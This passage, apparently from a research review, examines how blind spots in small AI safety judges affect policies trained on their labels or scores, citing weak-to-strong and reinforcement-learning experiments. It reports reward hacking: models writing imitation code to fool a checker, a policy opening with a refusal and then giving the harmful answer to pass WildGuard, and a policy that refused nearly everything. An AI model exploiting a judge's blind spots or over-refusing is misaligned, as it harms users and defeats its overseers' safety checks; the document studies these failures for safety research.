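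### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the end point of an ideal optimization, but real training usually stops earlier. In the main runs of Lee, Moon and colleagues, the reward on harmful prompts ranged from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ was 0.001, so the penalty for caught harm could reach $1{,}000\beta$. At the optimum, caught harm would practically disappear. A difference of 0.01 between the scores of a safe reply and a missed harmful one would equal $10\beta$, enough to change their relative probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. But these runs lasted only 300 steps, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

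**Sampling.** In reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from replies that it produces. Each of those runs produced 76,800 replies, so a kind of harmful reply that occurs once in a million would probably never appear, and the policy couldn't learn that the judge rewards it. DPO can use pairs that another model wrote, so it can train on harmful replies that the policy itself would almost never produce.

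A judge's rare error can become common if the policy learns to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic, using an answer-checking program with deliberate errors built in. Accepting a wrong answer in this setup corresponds to passing a harmful reply. When the errors were random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar accuracy. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with an invented result, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", they mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving too soon.

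Complete collapse was possible even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, so a judge's recall before training may be a poor predictor of its recall on the replies the policy later learns to write. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that systematic errors behave much like random noise when the policy can't exploit them.

**Generalization.** The formula lets the policy set its probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from one changes its replies to others. This could help if learning to refuse open requests for someone's address also makes the model more careful with the man asking about choirs. It could also do harm if the model learns from the judge's labels that any politely worded request deserves a full answer. A capable policy might even learn the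 standard the judge was meant to apply and avoid harm the judge would miss. Researchers study whether this happens by training strong models on the labels of weaker ones.

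## Experiments that train models on a weaker model's labels

The harms a judge misses do less damage if the policy trained on its labels learns to recognize them anyway. Before researchers could test for that, they had to find out whether a small judge's labels reduce harm at all. They did the early work in 2022 and 2023 with models now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how weak labels affect training than of how well today's small judges perform.

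### Judge size in 2022

Bai and colleagues tested whether language models of up to 52 billion parameters could pick the better reply in each of 438 pairs. They took 221 pairs from an earlier set and wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. In some of these, a reply that engaged with a sensitive question counted as better than one that evaded it. Larger models chose the better reply more often, and writing out their reasoning first improved their accuracy further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would do about as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

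In another test, the models had to decide whether an assistant had behaved harmfully in each of 254 conversations, which human raters had placed at one extreme or the other of a harm scale. The users had been trying to provoke the assistant, so their own messages were often harmful even when the assistant's replies weren't. Bai and colleagues suspected that this made the task harder for small models.

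Both tests measured only judging performance. The main training runs didn't vary the judge's size by itself, so they can't show how a smaller judge's labels would have affected the policy.

They did show that a judge's confidence affects the policy trained on its labels. A judge that reasoned in writing usually gave one reply a probability near 1, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the formula in the previous section, this limit keeps the reward gap between two replies within ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It would shrink both the mistaken bonus for hidden harm and the correct penalty for open harm, without reversing either.

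### Labels from a 7B and a 30B model

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained policies on labels from two versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. The versions had 7 and 30 billion parameters, and neither had been trained to follow instructions. Each version wrote two replies to each of about 40,000 conversations, many of which contained offensive text, and then judged which reply was better using the 16 instructions from *Constitutional AI*. The remaining steps followed the usual RLAIF method, and every run started with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the policy.

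RLCD needs no judge. The model writes one reply after a cue such as "harmless response" and another after a cue such as "harmful response", and RLCD automatically counts the reply to the harmless cue as better. The table compares RLCD with ordinary judging.

| Measure | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's agreement with human labels, judge method | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Reward model's agreement with human labels, contrast method | 52.4% | 55.9% |
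| Human harmlessness scores of the policies, judge vs. contrast | 3.38 vs. 5.62 | 4.29 vs. 4.71 |
| GPT-4's choice of the less harmful policy, judge vs. contrast | 15.2% vs. 84.8% | 39.7% vs. 60.3% |

The agreement figures come from 2,000 pairs in which people had marked the less harmful reply, so guessing would give 50%. People compared the two policies on 200 prompts to produce the human scores. The two scores always add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. GPT-4 compared the policies on 1,000 prompts.

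The 7B judge's labels may not have reduced harm at all. In GPT-4's comparisons, the contrast-trained policy beat the judge-trained policy about as often (84.8% of the time) as it beat the untrained LLaMA (82.8%). The 30B judge's labels did help. With the larger model, the contrast-trained policy beat the untrained LLaMA 78.9% of the time but beat the judge-trained policy only 60.3% of the time.

However, the 30B model also wrote the replies it judged, so better replies could explain part of its advantage. To test the labels separately, Yang, Klein and colleagues had the judge relabel the pairs from the contrast method, leaving the replies unchanged. GPT-4 then compared policies trained on the original labels with policies trained on the judge's labels. It found the original-label policy less harmful in 86.0% of comparisons with the 7B model, but in only 54.6% with the 30B model. The 7B model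 was evidently better at writing one harmful and one harmless reply than at telling them apart afterward.

The contrast pairs should also have been easier to label than ordinary pairs, because the cues made the two replies differ more. In one ordinary pair, both replies helped a user spread a damaging claim about someone, yet the 7B judge preferred one by 58% to 42%, a clearer preference than it had for most pairs.

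### Why labels that disagree with people can still reduce harm

Purely random errors would lower agreement toward 50% but not below it, so 35.6% suggests that the 7B judge made systematic errors, at least when judged against the human labels. Yang, Klein and colleagues offer two possible causes. Some of the 16 instructions also ask for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. A small model might also simply match the word "harmful" in an instruction to the more harmful reply and pick that one.

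In another run with the 7B model, the instructions mentioned only harm, toxicity, ethics and offense. GPT-4 still preferred the contrast-trained policy in 80.3% of comparisons, so the requests for helpfulness can't explain most of the failure. In a second run, Yang, Klein and colleagues replaced the judge's probabilities with all-or-nothing labels, and the contrast-trained policy still won 85.3% of the time. This suggests that the policy didn't fail mainly because the original labels were too weak to teach it much. That had been a plausible explanation because most of the reward model's wrong preferences must have been slight, given that it assigned the reply people preferred an average probability of 49.2%.

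Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt raised agreement to 40.6% for the 7B model and 57.0% for the 30B model, so only the larger one did better than chance. Yang, Klein and colleagues see the same pattern in Bai and colleagues' results on the 254 conversations, where judges seemed to need both worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters.

Higher agreement didn't produce a better policy overall. The policy trained on the 30B judge's improved labels repeatedly gave a stock reply. For example, when a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it said it wasn't sure how it could help. GPT-4 rated this policy less harmful than the contrast-trained policy in 57.9% of comparisons but more helpful in only 43.1%. The policy trained without worked examples had lower agreement but didn't repeat a stock reply.

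That policy behaved reasonably even though its reward model disagreed with people more often than not. Yang, Klein and colleagues suggest that this is because the human labels contain errors or biases. Bai and colleagues describe one such bias in data from the same period, in which workers rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". Several of the judge's instructions discourage preachy or overreacting replies, so a judge that followed them could prefer a careful explanation where the human label favored an evasion. Such a disagreement would come from different standards rather than a failure to notice harm.

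Lee, Phatale and colleagues found a similar mismatch on harmlessness data from the same collection. A reward model trained on human labels agreed with other human labels 72.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for one trained on AI labels. But new raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained with AI labels, and only 76% from the one trained with human labels. The AI judge was the largest of the three they used, so the result doesn't apply directly to small judges.

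Another, simpler reason may be that the reward model only had to rank the policy's own replies correctly, whereas the 2,000 test pairs contained replies from other models. It could have ranked the policy's replies better than its agreement score suggests.

Yang, Klein and colleagues didn't separate implicit from explicit harm, so a policy could have improved by avoiding slurs while remaining just as willing to answer the man asking about choirs. All their experiments were in English. Unlike a modern small judge, the 7B judge had no training to follow instructions. Its failure is weak evidence about the 8B guard classifiers in the earlier sections, which all had safety training.

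### A smaller judge for summaries

Lee, Phatale and colleagues varied the judge's size only on summarization, where the labels were unrelated to harm. They used Google's PaLM 2 models as judges and named their sizes but didn't give parameter counts. Agreement with human preferences was 78.0% for the Large model, 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small.

The policies differed much less than the judges. People preferred the policy trained on the largest judge's labels to a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained on the smallest judge's labels. This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

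Training may have averaged out some of the smallest judge's errors. The reward model trained on its labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge itself did, although the two figures come from different test sets. The judge's position bias also fits this explanation. When it picked the same position in both orders, it chose the second summary 99% of the time, and averaging the two orders largely cancels this error. But a judge that misses euphemisms would miss them in either order, so the small loss on summaries gives little reason to expect a small loss on hidden harm.

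Reward models that agreed more often with people also didn't always lead to better policies. In another comparison on summaries, the reward model with 77.9% agreement led to a worse policy than the one with 74.2%. Lee, Phatale and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

### Students that outperform their labeler

In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family, some pretrained with millions of times more compute than others. They trained a weak model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another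 copy of the strong model on correct labels to measure the ceiling, the best result they could expect.

Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

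Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The task closest to a judge's was predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer, but there students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues trained only reward models on this task, not policies.

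A student can beat its supervisor overall and still make all of its supervisor's errors on hidden harm. The invented judge from the previous section mislabels about 3% of all pairs because of open harm and about 26% because of hidden harm. A student that corrected every error on open harm and none on hidden harm would recover 10% of the gap between that judge and perfect accuracy. Nothing shows that this happened with the ChatGPT data.

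### Which errors a student copies

Student models copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if both were wrong on some of the same examples. Those examples may have been hard for any model. But when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose early in training and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. This suggests the student first learned the intended task and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

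Stopping training at the best moment would have increased the recovered share by about 5 percentage points in the ChatGPT setting and 15 on the language tasks. A developer can't do this, though, because finding the best moment requires correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that one model's mistakes may be hard for another to reproduce from limited data. They expect that a student with unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly. Adding more labels from a small judge could therefore make a blind spot worse, even though it would reduce the effect of random errors.

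Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. The extra term wasn't the best method for the ChatGPT data. It also relies on the student already having the right answer, so greater confidence won't help a student detect coded insults if it classifies them as harmless.

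In preliminary tests, students also improved more on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors were hard to imitate. Randomly flipped labels are hard to imitate because nothing in the text predicts them. A student could easily learn an error that follows a simple rule, such as "pass anything in a polite tone". A small judge's errors on hidden harm might be harder to copy when they have many unrelated causes than when they come from one such rule.

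These supervisors also had an advantage over many AI judges because Burns and colleagues had trained them on correct labels for the task. A general-purpose chat model given a written instruction hasn't had that training, and its errors may be more systematic.

### Unsafe prompts and toxic text

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tested the idea on harm, but with much smaller models. They used two versions of GPT-2, both with well under a billion parameters, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Their data included 6,421 unsafe prompts, mostly requests from published safety tests, and 5,047 safe ones.

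The supervisor was 72.5% accurate, the student 75.0%, and the model trained on correct labels 86.3%. The student recovered about 18% of the gap, close to what Burns and colleagues found for ChatGPT preferences. Ye and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the student corrected misses or false alarms. On the one unsafe prompt they describe in detail, both the supervisor and the student missed the danger and answered the request.

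They also tried to remove random errors by training several supervisors on different random samples of the data and having them vote. Voting improved the supervisor's accuracy only from 72.5% to 73.1% and the student's from 75.0% to 75.4%. The supervisors probably made most of their errors on the same examples, so voting couldn't correct them. A shared blind spot would explain this, but so could a general difficulty with the task.

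In the toxicity experiment, the student learned from text that a weaker model had written, not from labels. An automatic classifier then scored new text from each model between 0 and 1. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the strong model trained on the original non-toxic text. By the formula above, the student recovered about 63% of the gap. (Ye and colleagues print 0.373, which is the share that remained.)

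The larger recovery isn't evidence that students learn to avoid hidden harm. If the toxicity classifier is less sensitive to implicit insults than to explicit ones, a student could lower its score by avoiding crude words. The original training text also included only passages that the same classifier had scored below 0.5, so any harm it misses could have been in the data from the start.

### When another goal competes with the judge's labels

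Developers usually train a policy to be helpful as well as harmless. In the previous section's example, the judge failed to notice hidden harm and, because it preferred fuller answers, ended up rewarding that harm. A separate helpfulness reward could have the same effect. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to a strong student when a goal such as helpfulness conflicts with a weak supervisor's harmlessness labels.

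The experiments started with models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, and later used models with up to 70 billion. A weak model learned from 4,000 correctly labeled pairs of replies, then labeled another 4,000 pairs to train a stronger student model. The student trained either on these labels alone or with a competing goal as well. In one version of the competing goal, the student received an extra reward whenever it favored the harmful reply. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful replies.

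Yang, Shen and colleagues looked for pairs that the student got right without the competing goal but wrong with it. They calculated what share of these new errors were on pairs that the strong model "knew" and the weak model didn't. A model counted as knowing a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gave the better reply a probability of at least 75%. Errors on such pairs appeared in almost all the experiments, and their share grew as the capability gap between the models widened.

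This is the most direct evidence so far that a capable student can fail in areas beyond its supervisor's ability. A model may be able to recognize a harmful reply and still learn to prefer it, because training doesn't reliably penalize that choice.

Yang, Shen and colleagues call this "deception", but their measure only counts where the errors occur and doesn't test for an intention to mislead. A simpler explanation follows from the mathematics of label error, and it doesn't require the student to have learned what the weak model can't recognize. When the weak model is unsure, its labels teach the student only a small preference for the safe reply, and even a modest reward for helpfulness can outweigh it.

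The share may also grow partly because a more capable student is able to label correctly more of the pairs that the weak model can't. A larger share of its errors would then fall among those pairs even if the errors were spread at random.

Training an intermediate-size model on the weak labels, then using it to label data for the strong model, reduced the problem somewhat. Burns and colleagues had tried this and found that it helped with chess puzzles but didn't improve reward models. An intermediate judge might help a developer who has a small judge, but probably not enough to remove a blind spot.

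### A theoretical limit on what students can correct

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze why a student improves on its supervisor at first and then stops. They use a simplified mathematical model in which learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with many dimensions. The correct direction is $v^*$, the student's current direction is $w$, and $L$ is the student's average loss on the supervisor's labels. If the student starts close enough to the correct direction, they prove that

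$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w-v^*\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|w-v^*\|^2-\phi\,\|w-v^*\|$$

A positive value on the left means the next training step tends to move the student toward the correct direction. The constant $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would move it that way, and $\phi$ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's errors can change the average training step.

The right side is positive when the student's distance from the correct direction is greater than $\phi/\mu$, so the student is guaranteed to make progress despite the supervisor's errors. Once the student gets closer than that, the supervisor's bias may cancel the correct signal or even move the student away from the correct direction.

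This matches the difference between random errors and blind spots. Random errors largely cancel out in the average training step, so only consistent errors add to $\phi$.

Pre-training, the initial training on ordinary text, matters because it puts the student close enough to the correct direction for the guarantee to apply. In this mathematical model, a student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. The proof covers only students that start within a maximum angle of the correct direction, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the version of the mathematical model, although simulated students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of partly trained copies of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models, and found that students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough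 pre-training.

The theory gives some reason for optimism about large policies, which may have learned a lot about euphemism and manipulation before any judge labels their replies. But the guarantee applies to average loss over all examples. If hidden harm is rare, a student can have a low average loss and still get most of the hidden cases wrong. Yao and colleagues' model also doesn't include a competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could favor harmful replies in those cases.

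### Separating blind spots from general inaccuracy

None of these experiments trained policies with judges of different sizes and then tested those policies separately on implicit wording, fiction, multi-turn requests and other languages. Comparing a small judge with a large one wouldn't be enough to isolate the effect of blind spots, because the small judge would probably make more errors of every kind, and random mistakes could also make its policy more harmful.

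A control group with random errors could separate these causes. Researchers could start with a fixed set of reply pairs that people have labeled carefully. They would train one policy on the small judge's labels for those pairs, and another on the human labels with enough of them flipped at random to match the judge's overall error rate. For the invented judge, the earlier formula predicts that the first policy would learn to favor hidden harm, while the second would still learn to avoid it.

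If human raters then found much more hidden harm in the policy trained on the judge's labels, the likely cause would be a blind spot in the judge. Repeating the comparison with larger policies would show whether stronger policies correct it. If they do, the difference in hidden harm between the two policies should shrink as they grow.

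## Experiments that use a judge's score as the reward

In most of the weak-to-strong experiments, the student learned from a fixed set of labels. When a judge scores the policy's replies during training, the policy keeps writing new ones and may come across harmful replies that the judge rewards. Lee, Moon and colleagues used 23 training runs to test whether this happens, in the most detailed experiment so far on this question for harm. In each run, they measured how much harm the judge missed early in training and later on.

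### The judge and its confidence threshold

Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial service that returns probabilities and writes no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 16 other judges on general tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers. Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 Astra cost about $12. Jev was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 when the verdict was clear from the text, but 7 to 28 percentage points less accurate on expert knowledge, code, math and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work something out. A judge also has to infer implicit harm, so Jev may be weak there too, although the paper didn't test that. The low price suggests a small model, but Jev's size is undisclosed, so results for Jev apply to small judges only by analogy.

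If $p$ is the probability of harm that Jev gives for a reply, Jev's confidence in its verdict is

$$c = \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

so a reply with $p = 0.02$ and one with $p = 0.98$ both have a confidence of 0.98. Lee, Moon and colleagues then needed a threshold above which a developer could trust the verdict. They took 100 labeled replies and chose the lowest confidence at which at least 95% of the verdicts were right, which was 0.93. A developer can send verdicts below the threshold to a stronger and more expensive judge. A harmful reply with $p$ below 0.07 never gets that second check, because Jev is confident that it is safe. Lee, Moon and colleagues call such a reply a confident miss.

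### Confident misses before training

Before training anything, Lee, Moon and colleagues ran Jev on 1,609 chatbot replies that people had labeled, 267 of them as harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful replies (11%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. It gave no confident verdict on 19% of all the replies. Roughly 98% of its confident verdicts were right, but that figure doesn't show what share of the harmful replies it passed.

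They also ran two small guard classifiers on the same replies, letting each be unsure about the same share of them. Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) confidently missed 29 harmful replies and WildGuard (7 billion) missed 33. Llama Guard 3's misses included 15 of Jev's 30, and WildGuard's included 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 and Jev would have shared about 3 misses. A developer who added either classifier as a second opinion would still miss about half of Jev's 30. The three judges may share a blind spot, or the people who labeled those replies may have used a stricter standard than all three.

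A higher threshold reduces confident misses but leaves more replies for the stronger judge. At 0.99, Jev confidently missed only 1.9% of the harmful replies, but it gave no confident verdict on 63% of all replies, which the stronger judge would have had to assess. Updating Jev made little difference, since the next version had 29 confident misses. Crude tricks also had little effect. Adding a sentence claiming that a harmful reply was safe, or that an authority approved of it, changed at most 1.7% of the verdicts and none of the confident ones.

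### Two policies and six rewards

The policies were Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), both already trained as assistants. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions. Each prompt was a single message, so the experiment didn't test harm that a user spreads over several turns.

Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares replies to the same prompt. The policy writes eight replies, the judge gives each a reward $r_i$, and the training program calculates

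$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight rewards are the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Because of the division, a small difference in reward can have a large effect when the other differences in the group are also small.

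The main reward for a reply to a harmful prompt was $1-p$. A second version turned Jev's probability into a yes/no verdict, giving a reward of 1 to any reply with $p$ below 0.5 and 0 to any other. Two versions used yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o mini, an older commercial model from OpenAI, one for every reply to a harmful prompt and the other only for the replies Jev was unsure about. Another version kept Jev's probability and added a score for helpfulness on the other prompts. The last version replaced Jev with WildGuard. On borderline and ordinary prompts, every version rewarded the policy for not refusing.

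Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (an open OpenAI model with 120 billion), measured harm without affecting the reward. A reply counted as missed harm if a reference judge classified it as harmful and the judge used for training had confidently passed it. The two reference judges agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.62), so a result that appears under both deserves more trust than a result that appears under only one.

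The table gives the results for the Llama policy according to Qwen3Guard. Each cell compares the first 50 of the 300 training steps with the last 150. The two runs in each row differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the prompts.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Missed harm, % of replies, run 1 | Missed harm, % of replies, run 2 | Missed share of all harm, run 1 | Missed share of all harm, run 2 |
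|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 14% → 18% | 13% → 32% |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness score | 1.25 → 0.47 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 16% → 15% | 11% → 28% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 14% → 24% | 10% → 30% |
| Jev's probability, GPT-4o mini if unsure | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.65 → 2.27 | 14% → 18% | 11% → 20% |
| GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict | 1.67 → 2.71 | 2.17 → 2.60 | 12% → 26% | 10% → 20% |
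| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 3% → 55% | 2% → 33% |

(WildGuard had a stricter confidence threshold of 0.99, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.)

### Less missed harm with a probability as the reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues trained 11 policies on Jev's probability. These include runs on both models, runs with the helpfulness score and three runs with different training settings. Missed harm fell in all 11 when measured with Qwen3Guard, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. When measured with gpt-oss, it fell in 10. Missed harm usually became a larger share of the remaining harm, so these runs show concentration, as defined earlier, and little sign of escape.

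Whether the two kinds of harm fell by similar amounts depended a lot on chance. In the first Llama run with the plain probability reward, missed harm fell by 64% and all other harm by 72%. In the second, with the same settings, missed harm fell by only 25% and all other harm by 78%. Two runs per setting are too few to tell which result is typical.

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. Training a model to avoid text that a toxicity classifier flags can make the model less toxic overall while leaving a larger share of the remaining toxicity undetected.

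Training reduced harm but also made the policies less useful. On a set of ordinary instructions, the two Llama policies trained on Jev's plain probability wrote answers that averaged 183 and 283 tokens, down from 444, and gpt-oss preferred their answers to the original model's in only 23% and 34% of cases. The two Qwen policies refused 48% and 77% of a set of borderline prompts, up from 18% before training. Some of the missed harm may have disappeared because the policies wrote less. But with the helpfulness score, the Llama policies' share of preferred answers rose to 59% and 53%, and missed harm still fell by about two thirds, so shorter and less useful answers can't be the whole explanation.

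### More missed harm with a yes/no reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues changed only how the training program used the judge's score, turning Jev's probability into a yes/no verdict. The result was escape, with missed harm rising by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Measurements with gpt-oss also showed a rise in both.

Judged by HarmBench, a standard safety test made up of harmful requests, the yes/no reward would have appeared to work. The original Llama model gave harmful answers 28.7% of the time, and the two trained policies about 16% and 17%. The total share of harmful replies during training also fell, although in one run only from 17.1% to 16.5%.

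The likely reason is that a probability can distinguish replies that get the same yes/no verdict. Suppose Jev assigns a $p$ of 0.001 to a refusal and 0.06 to a subtly harmful reply. Both pass, but the refusal gets a reward of 0.999 and the harmful reply gets 0.94. If the other replies in the group are refusals, GRPO divides this small difference by an equally small standard deviation and pushes the policy strongly away from the harmful reply. With a yes/no reward, both replies get 1, so training doesn't favor the refusal. That corresponds to case (a) in the earlier table of invented policies.

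This explanation works only if Jev usually gives missed harm a slightly higher $p$ than it gives safe replies. The study doesn't report that comparison, but it does show that the yes/no reward distinguished between replies less often than the probability did. In the Llama runs, all eight replies to a harmful prompt got the same reward in 92% of groups under Jev's yes/no verdict, compared with 70% to 75% under its probability. Meanwhile, the policy kept getting rewards for not refusing borderline and ordinary prompts. With so little training signal against harmful replies, it may have become more willing to answer harmful prompts too.

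The evidence that the form of the reward matters comes mostly from one policy. GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdicts also increased missed harm in the Llama runs, but not significantly. Missed harm fell slightly in all four Qwen runs that used GPT-4o mini, again not significantly. Lee, Moon and colleagues didn't try Jev's yes/no verdict on Qwen.

Much of the increase may have come from health prompts. Measured with Qwen3Guard, missed harm under Jev's yes/no verdict rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on medical and mental-health prompts, but by only 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. Harm is plausibly easy to miss in health advice, since a dangerous answer can sound like ordinary guidance. However, Lee, Moon and colleagues looked for this difference only after they had the results, and measurements with gpt-oss showed no significant change on health prompts.

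### A refusal followed by the harmful answer

WildGuard has 7 billion parameters, so the two runs that used it are the study's only direct evidence about training on a small judge's score. The study measured missed harm with two reference judges. It barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Only the first of these increases was significant.

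Most of the replies behind this increase began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. The policy seems to have learned to open with a refusal because that was enough to get a harmful answer past WildGuard. These replies also got past Qwen3Guard, which labeled only 18 of 310 of them "Unsafe". Lee, Moon and colleagues wouldn't have noticed the increase if Qwen3Guard had been their only reference judge.

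Results on two safety tests conflicted in the same way. HarmBench's success rate fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%. But the average score on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean answers help more with a harmful request, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. Nobody checked the WildGuard policies' replies by hand, so gpt-oss may have counted some harmless ones as harmful. For example, a reply that says "I can't help with that" and then describes in general terms how the request might work could be harmful or harmless.

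### The human audit

The 200 replies in the human audit mentioned earlier came from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a KL penalty ten times as strong as in the main runs. Jev confidently passed 60 replies that Qwen3Guard flagged, and eight of those (13.3%) had a final human label of "harmful". Two of the 98 replies that both judges rated safe were also labelled harmful, for a total of 10 confident misses.

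The reference judges overstated Jev's misses by this human standard, but their scores may still reflect the direction of change correctly. If Qwen3Guard exaggerates missed harm by about the same factor early and late in training, the measured fall from 1.48% to 0.54% means that missed harm did fall by about two thirds. The audit can't confirm this because it included no replies from the beginning of training.

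The human labels are shaky too, because the annotators' agreement was low (a kappa of 0.21). When they disagreed, the final label followed one of them. Counting every reply that either annotator called harmful would have raised the share of harmful replies among the 60 from 13.3% to 33.3%. Requiring both to agree would have lowered it to zero, because none of the 10 confident misses got a "harmful" label from both annotators.

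Lee, Moon and colleagues gave the 10 confident misses to stronger judges. GPT-4o mini caught none of them. Two far more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Large and small judges may miss the same kinds of harm. Or those nine replies may have been borderline, and the larger models reasonably sided with the annotator who considered them harmless. With only 10 replies, a judge that catches one could also have a true recall of anywhere from almost 0% to about 45%.

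The larger judges did much better on replies that Jev was unsure about. The audit included 40 such replies, nine of them harmful. GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 26% of the harmless ones. Sending Jev's unsure verdicts to a stronger judge can therefore correct some of its errors, but not the cases where Jev confidently judges a harmful reply harmless, because those aren't sent to the second judge.

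Using a second judge didn't clearly help in training either, at least when that judge was GPT-4o mini. The two Llama policies trained with both judges were about as likely to answer HarmBench's requests as those trained on Jev's probability alone. But they refused 50% and 39% of the borderline prompts, compared with 26% and 16% for the policies trained on Jev alone. GPT-4o mini's many false alarms probably taught them to refuse more often.

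The audit also didn't sort the misses by how the harm was hidden. They could include euphemisms, stories, and plainly worded advice that people disagree about. A developer would need that breakdown to tell whether a particular blind spot had grown during training.

### A 4-billion-parameter judge and the reward for refusing

Most developers also care how a policy behaves when it isn't being harmful, and this can determine whether a judge's blind spot matters. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) used the 4-billion-parameter version of its guard classifier to train a policy of the same size. In the first experiment, a reply got a reward of 1 if the classifier labeled it "Safe" and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to refuse almost everything, and its refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

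The easiest way for a policy to satisfy such a judge is to refuse every prompt, which it can do without exploiting the judge's blind spots. Lee, Moon and colleagues prevented this by rewarding answers to harmless prompts. The Qwen Team instead added a helpfulness score from a separate model. A reply that the guard classifier labeled unsafe could score no higher than −10, a refusal could score no higher than −5, and every other reply got its full helpfulness score.

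This cut refusals to 5.3%, but it also created a setup in which the classifier's blind spots can do the most damage. If the classifier misses the harm in a detailed reply, the policy gets the full helpfulness score, whereas it loses at least five points for refusing.

After training, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the policy's replies safe, but a much larger model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, rated only 86.5% safe. Before training, the figures were 64.7% and 47.5%, so both judges measured a large improvement. Before training, WildGuard must have passed at least 33% of the replies that the larger model considered unsafe. After training, it must have passed at least 86% of such replies.

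That looks like concentration, but it differs from the Jev study because WildGuard wasn't the judge used in training. The remaining harm seems to have collected in replies where a different small judge also misses it. But the two judges may have different standards, and since the Qwen Team didn't have people check the disputed replies, we can't tell from the figures which judge was right.

### Which errors a policy exploits first

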